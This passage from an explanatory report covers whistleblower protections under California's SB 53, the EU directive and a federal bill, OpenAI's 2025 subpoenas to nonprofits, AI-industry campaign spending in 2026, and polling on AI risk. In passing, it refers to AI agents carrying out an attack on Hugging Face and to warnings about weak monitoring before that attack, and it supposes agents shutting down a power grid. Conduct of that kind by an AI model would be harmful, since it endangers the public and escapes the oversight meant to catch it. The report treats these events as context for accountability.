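- She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.
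- The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which under this law means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- She must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

Because of the threshold, the law could protect her if she thought the agents might shut down a power grid and cause $2 billion in damage, but probably not if she thought they might steal $200 million from a bank. It could still protect her if she reported that the company had broken SB 53 itself, for instance by ignoring its published safety framework.

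SB 53 also limits who can receive a protected disclosure, and its list includes neither METR nor newspapers. Korbak and Balesni probably held jobs the law covers, and it could protect what they told their managers if the danger was specific and large enough. Balesni's view that AI might kill everyone is presumably too general to qualify. This part of the law would not protect their messages to Greenblatt, because he was neither an official nor a colleague with authority to act.

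If one of them sued under SB 53, he would first have to show that a protected report had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. A company could hardly meet that standard by citing an unspecified breach of trust. A lawsuit might therefore produce the explanation that OpenAI has declined to give, although a judge could keep some of it confidential.

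SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. OpenAI already had a hotline, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Such channels are more useful when senior people don't know about a problem than when they have heard the concern and disagree with it. The latter is roughly what happened to the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

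The engineer would have better protection if she worked in Paris. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered the AI Act. That act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignored a danger of this kind might be breaking the law. She could go to the authorities without complaining internally first. She could also go public if the authorities took no appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months, or if she had reason to believe the public was in imminent danger. If the company then dismissed her, it would have to prove that it had another reason.

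The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, was written for cases like hers. As introduced, it covers reports that a company failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of victims, and she wouldn't need to identify a law that was broken. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of weak security that could let someone steal the technology, which was Aschenbrenner's complaint. An employee who won could get her job back and double her lost pay, and an employment contract couldn't make her give up these rights.

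The bill protects reports only to managers, regulators and Congress, so it probably wouldn't have protected Korbak's messages to an outside evaluator. A court would also have to decide when a danger is "specific", which is difficult for a technology whose developers can't always predict what it will do. Supporters have also tried to add the protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but House and Senate negotiators often remove provisions that have little to do with defence.

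## Campaign money, subpoenas and public opinion, 2025 to 2026

AI companies have less power over critics they don't employ. They can't fire these critics or exclude them from a share sale, and few of the critics know company secrets. But in the summer of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it. A year later, people with a stake in how governments regulate AI were spending more than $100 million on the congressional elections.

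### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In an American lawsuit, either side can use subpoenas to legally demand documents or testimony from people who aren't part of the case. The nonprofits called OpenAI's demands overly broad and a form of legal intimidation.

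*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode, an AI safety group with three full-time staff, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode was campaigning for SB 53, the California law on safety disclosures, which was then a bill. The Midas Project, whose only employee is Tyler Johnston, had published a 50-page report called The OpenAI Files. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that on the evening of 19 August, Johnston's roommate texted him that a man was knocking on their door with legal documents. The San Francisco Foundation received its subpoena after leading a petition to California's attorney general.

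The recipients said OpenAI wanted their private communications about SB 53 and information about their contacts and funders, especially Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI also asked the Midas Project for communications with journalists. Some subpoenas covered every message that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News' summary of press reports, *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*.

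Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he had funded or coordinated its critics. The Decoder reported that Kwon also said sending a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards".

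This explanation is partly reasonable. If Musk had been secretly paying the critics, that could have mattered to the lawsuit, and OpenAI would have had trouble finding out any other way. It also explains why OpenAI chose critics, since any group Musk was paying to criticise it would be among them. But according to Particle News, six of the seven groups had taken no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. The groups that answered the allegation denied taking Musk's money. Johnston also pointed out that his organisation had criticised Musk's AI company, xAI, more harshly than OpenAI, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

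The scope of the demands is harder to explain. OpenAI could have asked only for messages to or from Musk and his employees, and for any payments from them. It didn't need a nonprofit's conversations about a California bill to find those, although the conversations would be useful to a company that wanted to know what its opponents were planning. Lawyers often ask for more than they need because they expect to bargain, so the broad scope is evidence of intimidation but doesn't prove it.

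In a post quoted in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that he saw OpenAI "trying to intimidate critics into silence". He supported this with an old remark by someone who had worked on a campaign with OpenAI's Chris Lehane, that "the goal was intimidation". The remark was about another campaign, so it is weak evidence of who chose these seven groups or why. An internal email listing the targets and the reasons for choosing them would be much better evidence.

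Calvin called the subpoena episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said insurers had refused to insure the Midas Project because of news coverage of the dispute, and suggested that making an organisation uninsurable was one way to restrict its speech. OpenAI may not have foreseen this, but a small nonprofit deciding whether to criticise the company would now have to consider the risk of being refused insurance.

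Calvin and Johnston still went to the press. SB 53 became law, and a few months later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. If other groups decided to keep quiet after reading about Johnston's insurance, their silence would not have appeared in news reports.

### The two campaign networks

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate its spending with candidates. It copied the method of Fairshake, a committee through which the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily on the 2024 elections. Leading the Future wants a single national approach to AI regulation, with few restrictions. Its opponents set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour stricter oversight.

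| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million in 2025 | $80 million by the summer or autumn of 2026 |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, about half |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising totals in the table come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reviewed federal filings. Most of the rest comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First supplied its own spending figure. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that has billions of dollars invested in AI companies, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president.

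The main Leading the Future committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The larger figure is the group's own total for its whole network. That network includes Think Big, which supports Democrats; American Mission, which supports Republicans; and the nonprofit Build American AI.

Meta planned to put $20 million into a California committee and $45 million into another for state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Musk spent at least $445 million on the same elections, far more than any of these sums.

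### Who paid, and was it true?

Paid messages don't silence anyone, and both sides have a right to campaign. Two fair tests of a paid message are whether the public could tell who was paying for it and whether it was false.

A super PAC has to name its donors in public filings, so any voter who looked could connect Think Big with Brockman. A voter who only saw the ad couldn't tell this from the name "Think Big", and the ad might not mention AI. Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects like immigration and economic opportunity, which voters cared about more than AI. An ad about immigration can be accurate and still leave viewers unaware that its sponsors chose the candidate for his views on AI.

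The name "Public First", like "Think Big", doesn't suggest an AI company. Anthropic publicly announced its first gift to Public First Action, $20 million, in February 2026, but it described the group as a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. HR NEWS writes that the side calling for tougher rules has "its own transparency problem".

Build American AI does worst on the first question, because it can run ads on political issues without disclosing who paid for them. Answering the second question would require checking each ad for accuracy, whichever network paid for it, because spending totals don't show whether an ad is false.

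Funders worried about AI risk also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms and publishes the newsletter Transformer, has received money from Open Philanthropy, which helped launch the Horizon fellowships in Congress. A grant gives a funder less control than an ad does, because an editor decides what to print, but it may still affect which stories reporters look for, much as Abdalla and Abdalla argued about professors' grants. Transformer reported, for example, that the AI search company Perplexity had given Leading the Future $100,000. Transformer's funding doesn't affect whether that report is true, but readers should be able to see who funds the publication beside the article, just as viewers should be able to see who paid for an ad.

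### What the money bought

Leading the Future's best-known victory was over Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June 2026. The network spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million on his side, so the race is a poor example of money deciding an election. One race also can't establish that attacking a candidate is cheaper than defending one.

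The more serious accusation is that the network wanted to use Bores as a warning to other politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said it sought to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which cites WIRED. If that worked, members of Congress would censor themselves, and they wouldn't have to explain why they never introduced a bill.

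The Bores race seems to have had nearly the opposite effect, at least in public. NDTV Profit reported that it mobilised supporters of AI safety, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thought members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money.

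The win rates in the table are a poor measure of what either network achieved. Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points.

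The November results are a weak test of the money's effect because the networks spent most of it earlier, in the primaries. They spent $50.7 million there, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS relays. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reported that Leading the Future alone spent $27.38 million on primaries. Primaries have fewer voters and less news coverage, so advertising may matter more in them. Measuring the effect of the spending would require comparing candidates who got the money with similar candidates who didn't.

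Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee his support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. But the network may need only a few reliable allies. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", which makes blocking a law much easier than passing one. The 2027 votes of the members it backed will be better evidence of its influence than the number who won.

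So far, campaign money hasn't kept AI risk off the agenda. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, and that they and allied groups have signalled that they will examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

### Voters against data centres

Voters' clearest verdict on AI in November was on data centres. Local measures to restrict them were on 41 ballots in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other trackers counted somewhat different sets of measures. In the NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

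Opposition to data centres is not a reliable measure of public concern about the dangers of AI, because many people object for other reasons. In August, a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 American adults found that 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. When asked to explain their views in their own words, about 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm, 15% mentioned quality of life, such as noise, and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The first three concerns could apply to any data centre, including one that did not run AI.

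The exit poll's most quoted result has a similar weakness. In the poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called it a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin say the issue was data centres, while The Free Press Journal says it was AI and data centres. If the question covered both, the answers don't distinguish fear of rogue agents from annoyance at electricity prices. The question also didn't ask voters to rank the issue against others. In an earlier poll that let them do so, Wisconsin voters ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

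People who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats, and in the August survey this was true even among people with the same party, ideology and demographic background. This doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, because people who already preferred a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's position on data centres, especially once so many Democrats were campaigning on it.

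### Worry in the polls

Surveys about AI itself are better evidence of whether warnings reached the public. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published on 8 October. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. People who said AI was developing too fast may fear for their jobs, as one truck driver interviewed by the reporters did, but the concern about human control is close to the fear described in extinction warnings.

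Other pollsters asked directly about catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. An October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post asked about the level of risk, and 33% said AI's growth posed a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These results are compatible, since people can worry about something they consider unlikely. But campaigners can quote Quinnipiac to say that three-quarters of Americans fear extinction, or ABC to say that most don't.

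The answers a survey offers matter as much as the question. All but one of the surveys in this table asked whether AI does more harm or more good, or whether it is good or bad for society, and the other asked whether its impact is positive or negative.

| Survey, 2026 | What people could choose | Share with the negative view |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | More harm, more good, or equal amounts | 39% |
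| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Negative, positive, or unsure | 39% |
| Quinnipiac, September | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Harm or help society | About 67% |

When Gallup (2026) let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% did. In polls with no middle answer, many of those people pick a side. The NBC figure is for voters, who differ from adults in general. Because of these differences, the table is not evidence that opinion worsened between September and November. Gallup's figures are more useful for measuring change because it repeated its question. The share choosing "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Quinnipiac's figure hardly moved between March and September 2026, despite the attack on Hugging Face in between.

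People also heard the warnings through the news. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for slower development. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be tens of millions of Americans. In the same poll, 73% worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. After winning re-election in November, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction."

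Two Quinnipiac poll questions come closest to measuring whether the public thinks companies are honest about AI risk. In March 2026, 76% of adults said that businesses were not "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI", up from 73% in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In September, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But "use of AI" could refer to a bank's customer service chatbot, and a person can distrust Sam Altman's motives while believing OpenAI's test results. Even a direct question would only measure suspicion, because the public cannot know what companies leave out.

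### Fear of being the only one

People may tell a pollster in private things they would not say at work. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that an opinion can fade from public life because its holders think it is unpopular, a process she called the spiral of silence. People fear isolation, she argued, so they keep checking which views are gaining ground in the press and among people they know. Those who think their view is losing ground say less, which makes the view seem rarer than it is and leads more of them to fall silent.

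Suppose 60 of a hypothetical company's 100 researchers think it is moving too fast and 40 disagree. If only 15 of the worried researchers speak up in meetings and 30 of the others do, a newcomer will hear twice as many people defending the pace as questioning it. She may conclude that her own doubts are unusual and keep them to herself, even if nobody has ordered her to and no manager knows.

A survey testing the theory has to ask people what they think, what they believe others think, and whether they would say their own view aloud. Noelle-Neumann asked people to imagine that a stranger on a long train journey brought up a controversial subject, and then asked whether they would like to join in. Later research found that the effect is real but small. In 2018, Jörg Matthes and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found a correlation of about 0.1 between feeling supported and speaking up, where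 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Under the spiral of silence theory, worried members of the public have little reason to keep quiet in 2026, because most people around them are worried too. The theory might have better described AI researchers before the 2023 extinction statement, whose organisers thought people were keeping quiet. Later that year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. Many researchers therefore took the danger seriously when they could answer anonymously. But the theory depends on what researchers thought their colleagues believed and whether they would have openly disagreed with them, which a median risk estimate doesn't measure.

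In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, which is strong evidence against the idea that nobody inside these companies dares to speak. Such a letter can also break a spiral of silence, because everyone who reads it learns how many others have signed. Some employees have spoken out individually, including Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, who said in September that there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years. He was still working there when The Straits Times published the remark. OpenAI staff also opposed a political donation by the company's president.

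Still, signing a letter with a thousand colleagues takes less courage than objecting alone in a meeting. The letter also came before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, so it can't show whether their former colleagues became more cautious afterwards, as Korbak says they did. And an employee who signs a letter about the dangers of AI in general may still be barred by contract from revealing a specific failed test.

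The polls have the same limit, since respondents could be very concerned about AI and still have no way to find out about specific incidents. When Quinnipiac found in September that most Americans were worried about human survival, the public hadn't yet heard about most of the incidents that California later counted against OpenAI. Public worry on this scale makes it hard to maintain that anyone has silenced the debate about AI risk, but people can debate a danger for years without seeing the facts that companies don't disclose.
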